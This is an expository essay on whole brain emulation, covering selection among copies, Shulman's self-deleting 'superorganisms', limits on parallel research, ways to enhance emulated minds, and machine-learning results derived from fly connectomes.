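Owners can get better workers by making many candidates and keeping the best. Hanson notes that ems would want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees whose results vary a lot, because an employer can copy the best trainee and ignore the rest.

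Statistics gives an estimate of the gain. If ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, the best of n random draws lies on average this far above the mean:

| Number of draws | Average position of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 |

The best of a thousand draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and increasing the number of draws to a million adds only about 1.7 more. The bell curve thins out so quickly that the best result grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. For example, if men's heights averaged 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of a thousand men would be about 198 centimetres. The tallest of a million would be about 209 and the tallest of a trillion about 225, and no realistic number of draws would include a man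 three metres tall.

This is why selection can reach the human extreme but not go far past it. On any normally distributed trait, the highest of the world's eight billion people should be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, higher than the best of a billion random draws. A project could scan that person if it could find her and she agreed. Hanson expects something like this. In his scenario, most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, who are about as elite by today's standards as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state.

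The figures in the table are also generous. They assume that the draws are independent, that ability is a single quantity and that the owner can measure it perfectly. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with job performance, the best scorer among a million will perform, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.9. The figures also assume that the bell curve holds in its far tail, where there are hardly any people to check it against.

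Above all, copies of one person start out identical and differ only through what happens to them afterwards, so they are not a random sample of humanity. If different training makes their abilities vary a fifth as much as abilities vary between people, the best of a million copies will be better than the average copy by about one standard deviation of human ability. That is a respectable gain, but an employer could get as much by hiring a somewhat abler person to begin with.

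Repeated selection could produce larger gains. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best performers to build the template for the next generation. The calculation for a single round doesn't limit the gains from many rounds, which depend on whether every round produces new variation. Better teaching will presumably run out of easy improvements, as it does with ordinary students. Altering the emulated brain itself would supply much more variation, but the selected copy would no longer be the same mind with a better education.

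### Superorganisms

Shulman's main argument is about groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

The benefit comes partly from the way human performance varies over a day. People are tired or distracted much of the time, and they do no work while asleep. If an emulation saves its state regularly, which Hanson thinks would be practical every five subjective minutes, the group can find the moment when it was working best. For each short task, the group starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done, so every task gets a worker at her peak. If preparing for a job would take longer than the peak lasts, the group first trains a copy, saves it, and divides the rest of the job into short pieces. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold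 for tasks that take less than an hour, but it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds.

Some people might agree to deletion. Shulman points to a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. People in the first group might regard deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. Others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death, knowing that other copies would carry on. A project needs only a few willing people, because it can copy them as many times as necessary.

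Competition would then favour them. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody will make another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the rent. At that point even a modest productivity advantage lets one family of copies outbid the rest for computers, and those who refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. This assumes an open market. A government could forbid the practice, but Shulman doubts that a ban would last if rival states allowed it and their economies doubled every few weeks.

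Shulman also expects superorganisms to coordinate unusually well. If the group has thoroughly tested a saved copy's loyalties, every new copy starts with the same loyalties, and the group can delete each one before its loyalties change. Such copies could staff an army or police force whose members all hold the same views. Shulman considers this dangerous because it would suit a permanent dictatorship. It could also help keep the peace, because rival powers could send joint teams of trusted copies to inspect each other's laboratories. Neither outcome requires any member of the group to be more intelligent than the person originally scanned.

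### A hundred Einsteins

Most of these gains are in work that people already know how to divide, and research is harder to divide. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, while two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. He is writing about AI researchers, but his argument applies equally to copies of a person.

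Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, try them, and use the results to decide what to try next. Good tools can shorten this sequence. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once. Progress therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for dividing up and recombining their work, and copying directly increases only the number of researchers.

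Emulated researchers would have some advantages over a human team, since new copies would need no introduction to the project and would understand one another's habits and shorthand. Trammell expects a large one-time gain of this kind from AI researchers, because they can share their entire working context. After that, further gains from a growing population would again depend on better methods of coordination.

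Other economists are more optimistic. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research fields that speed one another up. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough. That condition is in dispute for work that involves cells, factories and telescopes. Trammell suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same research problem, to see at what size the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

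Copies of one person have a further weakness, which is that they share her blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins working on it than with just one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose N people each estimate some quantity, each with a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is

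√(r + (1 − r) / N).

For copies of one person, the correlation between errors, r, might be 0.8. Averaging the estimates of a million copies then reduces the error only from 1 to 0.89, because the copies tend to err in the same direction. Averaging the estimates of two people whose errors are unrelated reduces it to 0.71, so on these assumptions adding a second independent person reduces the error more than adding a million copies of the first.

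Owners can partly avoid this by copying several different people, or by educating copies separately before they meet. Trammell thinks that AI systems could eventually become more varied than human teams, since developers can alter an artificial neural network much more freely than a brain. An emulation begins as a copy of a brain, so its owner would probably do better to scan more people than to alter it.

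### Do speed and copies add up to greater intelligence?

Chalmers defines intelligence as independent of speed, so in his terms a mind that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. Bostrom's book uses broader terms. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, a system can be superintelligent through speed, through the combination of many smaller minds, or through "quality", meaning that it can do things that humans in practice cannot do at all. The choice of definition does not determine what a fast group of copies could achieve.

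History gives reason to expect a lot from such a group. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, but they could not have built an aeroplane or a computer. Those inventions came after a thousand years of work in which each generation started from the results of the last. If copies of able people could make similar progress in a few years, outsiders would see inventions that looked like the products of a far better mind. For most practical purposes, it might not matter to them that no individual in the group was a genius.

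Between speed and numbers, speed looks like the more useful of the two. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast mind can do nearly anything that a comparable group can, without having to divide the task or explain itself to colleagues. The exception is work that benefits from a variety of knowledge and approaches. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. They played far better than most of them could have alone, and they lost. (The result is less striking than it sounds, because Kasparov was reading the forum where they discussed their plans.)

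A simple calculation shows what copies can and cannot add. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, the attempts are independent, and anybody can recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts will succeed, and a more than 99% chance with 50,000 attempts. So copying can turn a very unlikely insight into a nearly certain one. But if the chance is zero, as it is for Vinge's dog, more attempts don't help. The attempts also have to differ, because a blind spot shared by all the copies would stop every one of them from seeing the answer. And if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the good idea is lost among thousands of bad ones. This is a bigger problem for political strategies than for mathematical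 proofs, which are easy to check.

The main question is therefore whether there are important problems that an unaided human mind has no chance of solving. In principle, a person with pencil, paper and enough patience can carry out any computation, including a simulation of a more intelligent mind. This is the basis of one argument that no such problems exist, but the simulation would take too long to be useful in practice. The least demanding spiking model of a human brain needs about 1.7 × 10^16 operations to simulate one second of thought. A person doing one operation every ten seconds would need about five billion years to simulate that second, and at a million times normal speed it would still take more than 5,000 years of clock time. The person would also not necessarily understand the thoughts being simulated, just as someone can copy out a proof in a foreign language without understanding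 it.

On the other hand, many people who try hard to learn some branch of mathematics never do, and a longer life might not help them all. There could also be ideas that no human could understand, just as no dog can understand algebra. Nobody can give a clear example, but we would expect that whether or not such ideas exist. The technologies that people can now describe all seem to be within reach of human reasoning, given time. That is some evidence that speed and copies would achieve a great deal, though people were always likely to list only technologies within their reach.

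A group of fast copies might eventually get around these limits by building a system more intelligent than they are. Bostrom distinguishes what a kind of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building another kind. Chalmers likewise suggests that emulated brains running on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might create AI beyond the human level much sooner than people could without them.

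## Can an emulated mind be made more capable, and not only faster?

Chalmers argues that copying a brain could produce human-level intelligence but would not, by itself, produce anything higher. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. He expects AI+ to follow soon after human-level AI, for these reasons:

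1. Whoever creates human-level AI will use an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards, people will be able to improve that method.
3. The improved method will produce AI+.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Chalmers expects machine learning to qualify because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and they have since done both many times. Ordinary reproduction does not qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar problem. The first emulations may be crude, and better scans and models would then bring them closer to the original person's ability. But once the copy is good enough, further work only makes it more exact, and even an exact copy of an accountant would be no better at accounting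 than the original.

So emulation must be combined with another method to produce a more capable mind. Besides using sped-up or copied emulations of researchers to build a different kind of AI, Chalmers suggests two other methods. Neuroscientists might learn enough from emulations to build a better mind from scratch, or engineers might modify the emulated brain. Only modification would make the emulated person herself more capable.

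In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers defends this possibility against the objection that nobody can design a greater intelligence without completely understanding their own. He answers that brute-force emulation could come first, and experiments on the emulation could then lead to understanding. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had also objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replies that only a small, finite extension is needed to get from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human. If a laboratory scanned one of the ablest people alive, even a modest improvement might make the copy more capable than any human.

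Chalmers also concedes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But a team of emulations would have to run about 160 million times faster than people to do five years' work in a second. At Hanson's limit of a million, the work would take more than two and a half minutes, even if the team never had to wait for an experiment.

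### Adjusting neurons and synapses

The simplest modification is to change numbers that the model already contains, such as how long a receptor stays open or how quickly a synapse strengthens. Drugs do something similar, but they act on every receptor they fit, throughout the body, whereas an engineer could change only one type of cell in one region. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* adds that an employer could give an emulated worker a simulated dose and then instantly return her to her undrugged state.

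Existing drugs give little reason to expect large gains. In a 2020 meta-analysis of studies on healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved cognitive performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. A gain of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Much of that gain may come from better attention, and a patient person could get the same benefit by taking longer.

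Genetic changes have done more in mice. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a part of the NMDA receptor. This receptor helps a synapse strengthen when the cells on both sides are active at nearly the same time. Young animals have more NR2B, which keeps the receptor open longer and so lets it link events slightly further apart in time. The altered mice recognised familiar objects better after one day and three days, but not after a week. They also learned a water maze faster and were quicker to stop fearing a signal that no longer came before a shock. In 2009 a team that included Tsien reported better memory in rats with the same change. By then, biologists had made around 30 strains of mice that learned or remembered better than normal.

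However, in 2001 another laboratory found that the NR2B mice also responded more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation, probably because the same receptors help the brain learn to be sensitive to pain. An engineer could leave an emulation's pain circuits unchanged if she knew exactly which ones they were.

In 2013, a team at the University of Rochester transplanted human glial progenitors into newborn mice. These cells develop into glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, and human glia grow larger and more branched than mouse glia. The mice's synapses strengthened more readily, and the animals did better in a maze and in tests of fear learning and memory for locations. Mice given mouse cells showed no such gain. But when the group later used glia grown from the cells of people with childhood-onset schizophrenia, the mice became anxious and slept abnormally. The spiking models described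 so far leave out glia, so nobody could try this modification in them.

These experiments show that evolution did not set every value to the level that works best in laboratory tests of memory, but they are much weaker evidence about human reasoning. Remembering an object for three days is a new ability for a mouse, which has no other way to keep a record, but a person could already do so by writing it down.

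### Adding cortex

An engineer could also give the emulation more neurons, particularly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning. Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that all cortical areas run variations of one basic algorithm, and that each area specialises according to the signals it receives. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a young animal's brain that normally handles sound, that part developed a map of what the eyes saw. If Sotala and Valpola are right, an engineer could copy generic cortex, connect it to the emulation and let experience train it, without designing a new circuit for each skill.

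They also describe an experiment that produced a true capability gain. Mice normally have two types of colour receptor. Researchers gave some mice the gene for a third, and their brains learned to use the extra signal without any redesign of the visual cortex, so they could tell apart colours that ordinary mice cannot. This is good evidence that senses can be added, though a new power of abstract thought would be harder to add.

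People with larger brains do score higher on intelligence tests, but only slightly. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 and signs that researchers had tended to publish the stronger results. In 2019 Nave and colleagues found 0.19 among 13,608 people in a British database. With a correlation of 0.24, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10%, should score

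0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points

higher on average. Brain volume then accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. If one extended the line to a brain twice the normal size, it would predict a gain of about 36 points, but nobody has a brain anywhere near that size to test it on. The correlation may also partly reflect things that affect both brain growth and test scores, such as childhood health. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's, with little or no difference in average scores, so volume alone clearly isn't what matters.

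The new tissue would also have to join a working brain without disrupting it. In 2014 Akers and colleagues increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus of adult mice after the animals had learned something, and the mice forgot more of it. The new cells' connections probably disturbed the circuits that stored the memory. An engineer could attach new cortex with very weak connections and strengthen them slowly. Adult brains are less adaptable than young ones, but Sotala and Valpola suggest keeping the added areas permanently plastic. Even if the new cortex needed 20 years to mature, as a child's does, an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would complete them in about a week.

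### Widening working memory

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at once, usually about four separate items. People with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. A notebook makes up for some of the limit, but it may not help much with noticing how eight things relate to one another. Expanding working memory is therefore one of the more promising ways to improve an emulated mind that extra time would not provide.

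In a 2016 meta-analysis, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme found that practising working-memory tasks makes people better at those tasks and similar ones, but does not convincingly improve their general reasoning. People may learn tricks for the task without increasing their underlying capacity.

An engineer could try to increase working memory capacity directly. In one common theory, the neurons in a group hold an item in memory by exciting one another, while inhibition between groups keeps the items distinct. Weakening the inhibition might make room for more items, but it could also mix them up or, at worst, start a seizure. Strengthening the excitation might make each item last longer, but the person could then find it hard to drop a thought. Neuroscientists still disagree about what sets the limit, so they cannot say which numbers in the emulation to change.

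### Links to ordinary software

An emulated accountant would at first use a spreadsheet by looking at a simulated screen and moving simulated fingers. The reading-group commenter thinks employers would soon find a better way. He thinks an emulation could search recordings of all its past conversations, and one working in a laboratory could always know what was in every flask.

The physical side of making an emulated mind more capable is easy, because the program running it can read or change any simulated neuron without surgery or scarring. Much more limited access has already helped people. Sotala and Valpola note that one patient controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes, and that cochlear implants, which typically stimulate the hearing nerve through 16 to 22, let many deaf people follow speech.

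Working out what the signals mean is harder. To send a multiplication to an ordinary processor, the program has to detect that the person wants to multiply, find the two numbers in her neural activity, and return the answer in a form her brain can use. But engineers may not have to decipher the whole neural code, because brains can learn to use new connections. Sotala and Valpola describe rats that learned to control the output of electrodes in their motor cortex using feedback delivered to their visual cortex. With enough practice, an emulation could presumably learn to use a calculator in a similar way.

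Another commenter thought that better memories and new ways of communicating would change people no more than the pencil, the telephone and coffee did. That seems right for arithmetic, since a person with a pencil gets the same answer more slowly. A perfect record of the past is more useful, but an emulated person still has to think of looking something up, so the record can't help her find a connection she has no reason to suspect.

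### Joining minds

Sotala and Valpola propose connecting two or more minds so that each can consciously use what the others know. In their example, a pattern in economics matches one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would see it. An economist and a physicist could spend months teaching each other, but they would first have to know it was worthwhile. If their brains worked as one, the match might come to mind.

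Their yardstick is the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million axons that connects the two halves of a brain. They guess that joining two people would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. For living brains that is far beyond current implants. For emulations it is a modest amount of data. If each of 250 million axons carries one spike a second, and each spike takes 8 bytes to describe, the traffic is

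250,000,000 × 1 × 8 = 2 billion bytes per second,

which an ordinary data-centre link can carry. At a thousand times normal speed it would be 2 trillion bytes per second, which is demanding but still far less than the traffic inside a large supercomputer.

It is hard to choose which neurons to connect. The two halves of one brain learn to interpret each other's signals as they grow up together, but two strangers' brains have not done this, and the cells that respond to the idea of inflation in the economist have no obvious counterparts in the physicist. To solve this, Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that would first learn to work with one person's brain and then connect to other people's.

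Copies of one person would be much easier to join, because at the moment of copying every neuron has an exact counterpart in the other copy. Hanson thinks that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. But fresh copies have the same knowledge, so they can't learn anything from each other. The best candidates may be copies that have spent a few years in different professions, which is long enough to learn different things but perhaps not long enough for their brains to encode knowledge very differently.

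Joining two brains could also have drawbacks. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, each half of the brain seems to attend to things separately. Sotala and Valpola therefore expect a direct connection between two brains to merge their two streams of attention into one. The degree of separation in split-brain patients is disputed, however. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues found that two of them could point out objects anywhere in view with either hand, though they could not compare objects on opposite sides of their view. If attention did merge, the economist and the physicist would know more together, but could no longer work on two problems at once. If the connection were later cut, each might also lose access to whatever the other's brain had stored. The exocortex is meant to keep several streams of attention separate while giving them a shared memory, but nobody has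 built anything like it.

### Is a brain too tangled to improve?

Hanson doubts that engineers could make emulated minds much more capable for a long time. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, so nobody will be able to reorganise an emulated mind usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks, of which he imagines about a thousand.

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, gives his reasons in an exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, who believed that engineers could build a generic, youthful mind from scanned ones. Hanson compares this to receiving dozens of old financial programs as object code, the machine instructions without the readable source code. The programs do similar jobs, but it would be very hard to work out from them how to write a general-purpose replacement. Programmers find it hard to tidy up old software even with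 the source code, because years of patches have come to depend on one another and a change in one place breaks something elsewhere.

Smigrodzki replies that brains are modular, that whole sciences exist to describe them, and that they organise themselves from a few basic principles. He notes that brain implants with a few hundred electrodes can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson answers that one case doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. He adds that programs which learn from data are no easier to decipher, and that different parts of the brain may not be written in the same "language".

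The size of the human genome gives each of them some support. It holds about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while the spiking model of an adult brain takes 8,000 terabytes. The rules for growing a brain are therefore at least ten million times more compact than the result, as Smigrodzki would expect. But 750 megabytes can hold a lot of tangled code, and biologists are still far from understanding it.

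Hanson's point is awkward for emulation. As he told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the appeal of emulation is that engineers can copy a mind without understanding all of it. But an engineer who doesn't understand the mind's higher levels of organisation has no guide to improving the copy.

Hanson also expected programmers to make emulations several powers of ten more efficient, which looks inconsistent with his pessimism about tweaks. Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky (2008) debate this in *Emulations Go Foom*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that modifying a brain might take superhuman intelligence, but that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the savings would come from cutting detail that the first emulations did not need. That answers most of the objection, because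 a programmer who doesn't know how a mind thinks can still check that a trimmed version behaves as before, whereas to improve the mind she has to find a change that makes it behave differently in the right way.

### Trial and error on a saved mind

A laboratory might find such a change without much understanding, if it could try enough changes. An emulation would be a far better subject than any living brain, because the laboratory could restore it exactly after each attempt, record every variable, and repeat the same day as often as it liked.

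Much smaller experiments would then be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

16 / d²

subjects in each group. For an effect the size of methylphenidate's, 0.2, that is 400 people per group. They need so many mainly because people differ from one another. If every subject starts as the same saved mind, only the variation from one run to the next remains. Suppose that is a fifth as large as the variation between people. The same effect then equals one standard deviation of the remaining noise, and 16 runs per group are enough.

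A blind search still gets large quickly. A 2023 atlas sorted the cells of the human brain into about 3,300 kinds. If a model has ten adjustable numbers for each of 3,000 kinds, raising and lowering each number in turn means testing 60,000 changes. Testing each change in 16 runs of one subjective day takes 960,000 days of emulated life. A thousand copies at a thousand times normal speed could finish in a day, but at neuroAIx's energy use per spike, they would draw 41 trillion watts, about twice humanity's current total power use. If an emulation at normal speed needed only the 20 watts of a living brain, the same search would draw 20 megawatts, less than today's fastest supercomputers use.

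About 1,500 useless changes would also look helpful by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold, so the laboratory would have to retest them. Testing combinations would be harder, because a thousand useful tweaks make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and two changes that each help may do harm together in a system whose parts affect one another. Trial and error therefore answers Hanson well for single changes, but poorly for improvements that need many coordinated changes.

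The researchers would also have to decide what to measure, because a change that raises test scores in a day might make the person obsessive or cruel over several years. Running the emulation faster would reveal such effects sooner, since ten subjective years at a thousand times normal speed take less than four days. Shulman suggests using earlier versions of an emulation to check how each change affects its motives, and testing some copies to destruction. Yudkowsky called experimenting on emulations in this way completely unethical, while Hanson saw no obvious wrong in it if the emulation volunteered. Anyone who thinks emulations can suffer has a strong reason to limit the search, because most random changes to a brain would presumably make the emulation's life worse.

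Nobody will be able to run such a search, even on an insect, for some time. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in their fly model to trace a circuit rather than to improve the fly, and the model has no learning ability to improve. A researcher could adjust it to respond to weaker traces of sugar, but a living fly with the same change might waste time on food not worth eating.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

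Small changes to receptors and growth genes arise by mutation all the time. If one of them made people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it should have spread long ago. Bostrom and Sandberg used this reasoning in 2009 to propose a test for enhancements, in which anyone who suggests one should be able to explain why humans have not already evolved that way.

They allow three kinds of good answer to the question of why evolution has not already made a given improvement. The trade-offs may have changed, so that something that took more resources than our ancestors could spare is practical now. The improvement may serve a goal that evolution did not favour, since evolution selects for surviving descendants and not for good mathematics. Or evolution may have been unable to reach the improvement, for example because it needs several changes that are each harmful alone.

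Emulation greatly changes some of the trade-offs. A brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the skull limits growth after that. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. An emulation has no skull and doesn't have to be born, its energy comes from a power station, and a programmer can set the signal delays to whatever works best.

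Kotrschal and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks in guppies in 2013. They bred the fish for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, and after two generations relative brain size differed by about 9% between the groups. Large-brained females did better in a test of learning about numbers. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring. An emulated guppy would avoid these drawbacks, so of the modifications proposed here, adding cortex is the one against which the evolutionary argument is weakest.

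The case for adjusting receptors is weaker, because many of the costs lie in thinking itself. A brain that learns faster may also overwrite old memories faster or learn too much from coincidences. Distractibility helped our ancestors survive, and a person who never gets distracted may fail to notice a fire. Moving the brain onto a computer doesn't remove these trade-offs, but it could let someone choose a different balance for each job, such as removing distractibility for proofreading.

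Natural selection is also slow to remove genetic variants that do little harm. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on test scores, and nobody carries the better version of all of them. Correcting them might produce a mind more capable than any that has lived, without any new design. But engineers would need to know what each variant does to the cells of a fully developed brain, and many probably act while the brain is growing, before anyone could scan it.

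Chalmers considers the broader objection that humans may be at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds this implausible because the space of possible programs is vast, and he thinks it would be extremely surprising if the meanderings of evolution had nearly exhausted it. This is a good reason to believe that better minds are possible, but a weaker reason to believe that a few adjustments to a human brain would produce one.

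### Would the gains build on each other?

An improved emulation could help to find the next improvement. The key assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the growth never stops on its own. But if a gain of 10% allows only a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21% above the starting point.

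Shulman set up a similar calculation for emulated researchers. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then research accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e rises as the researchers learn to make emulations more efficient. Capability gains would enter at the same point, since an abler researcher does more with the same hardware. If e grows in proportion to s, so that e = k × s, research doubles every 0.69 / (h × k) years, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times faster. If e grows only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

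Changes to a single brain design seem more likely to follow the slower pattern, because researchers would find the easiest changes first and each later one would have to work with all the others. Chalmers compares extending an existing method to climbing a hill, and expects more intelligent systems to find new methods that let them leap to higher hills. An emulated person who found such a method might design a successor that kept very little of the original brain.

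## Could emulation reveal algorithms that work without the copied brain?

Researchers might learn from an emulation how a brain solves some problem, then write a new program that uses the same method without the copied brain. For example, if they worked out how the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure, an engineer could build that learning rule into a robot with no human memories and no personality. Chalmers counts such discoveries among the ways to get from emulation to greater intelligence.

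A program built on a principle found in the brain would not be an emulation, so it would not have to store one person's synapses, as even a more efficient emulation must. It could therefore reduce hardware requirements much further. The human genome is far smaller than a map of an adult's synapses, so whatever general learning method people are born with must be far more compact than what they go on to learn.

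### What a fully observable brain could teach

Researchers could read every voltage and every synapse in an emulation, which they cannot do in living tissue. They could save the emulation's state, silence one type of cell for a tenth of a second, then restore the state and run the same moment again without the change. If the program reuses the same random numbers, any difference between the two runs comes from silencing those cells. Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that emulations would let people study nature's computational solutions and use them elsewhere, and he compares this to finding drugs in nature.

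A model of the fly's eye already allows experiments like this on a small scale. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 45,669 neurons that help a fly detect motion. The researchers took the wiring from electron microscope images, which left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these numbers by using deep learning to train the network to estimate how each part of a video was moving, without any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions of the model, which together correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to light or dark for all 32 cell types where biologists know the answer.

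The researchers could then look inside. A T4 cell, which responds to movement in one direction, receives fast excitation from one spot in the picture and delayed inhibition from a spot beside it. An edge moving the preferred way reaches the excitatory spot first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way starts the inhibition first, and the two signals then largely cancel. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines. (It was not new, though. Barlow and Levick proposed much the same mechanism for the rabbit's eye in 1965.)

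A wiring map can also suggest what a circuit does before anyone has built a working model of it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the fly's connections alone that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes.

### Why watching may not be enough

If people can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, as is possible according to the roadmap, an emulation could work perfectly without teaching its makers how intelligence works. Language models are a present-day example. A commenter on the online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that developers can already see every activation inside today's AI systems, but that this has not brought them closer to a theory of intelligence.

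In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods could explain how a 1970s microprocessor works. They applied the methods to a simulation of the chip, which they could observe completely, while it ran three old video games. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games, which could wrongly suggest that those transistors specialise in Donkey Kong. The methods did not reveal how the chip works.

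The most valuable algorithm would probably be the one by which people learn. Emulation is particularly weak at revealing it, because a scan does not show the learning rules and modellers have to put them into the program themselves. Engineers could try those rules in AI as soon as somebody found them, before the emulation ran. Running it might still show how billions of synapses following the rules produce learning, which is a separate and harder question.

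### What fly wiring has given machine learning

The clearest case of an algorithm taken from a brain predates the complete fly connectomes. In a fly, smell signals travel through about 50 channels to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from a few random channels. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, and the cells that stay active act as a tag for the smell. In 2017 Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha used this design to search for similar images, and it found matches more accurately than the usual random method. Liang and colleagues later used a similar design to learn the meanings of words from text.

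More recent work uses the wiring itself. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) kept the connections among a fly larva's 3,000 neurons at fixed strengths and trained only the layers that feed images in and read answers out. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) kept the pattern of the adult male fly's 25.6 million connections but trained all their strengths. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) borrowed only general features, such as separate channels for brightening and darkening.

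| Task | Fly-based network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes (Yu and colleagues) | 58% | 52%, with a random middle layer |
| Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes (Li and colleagues) | 66.25%, with 3.7 million adjustable numbers | 69.25%, with 11.7 million |
| Adding two numbers, up to a total of 100 (Cho and colleagues) | 92.8% | 67.9%, with rewired connections |
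| Matching sentences to the order of two sensations (Cho and colleagues) | 61.6% | 44.2% rewired, 8.7% fully connected |

None of these results is good enough to make an AI company switch. ResNet18, a standard image network, gets 83% on the small photographs, though it has many more adjustable numbers than the larva's network. On the larger set, the fly-inspired design has fewer numbers to store but needs about four times as many operations per image. It did better on chest X-rays, where a smaller version scored 92.6% against ResNet18's 91.6% and needed about a third of the operations. The network that does sums has 25.6 million trained connections and still gets one in 14 wrong.

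The comparisons are better evidence of whether the wiring itself helps. The fully connected network in the last row has about as many adjustable numbers as the fly network, but only 5,058 units to the fly network's 166,700. It scored 8.7%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, so it probably never learned the task, and beating it is little evidence that the wiring helps. The rewired networks are a better test because every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs but gets different partners. On the language task, none of 20 rewired networks matched the one with the fly's real wiring.

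Some feature of the fly's wiring therefore seems to help, but it may be a simple one. In the real network, 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. If these two-way connections explain the advantage, engineers can add them to any network without copying a fly's brain.

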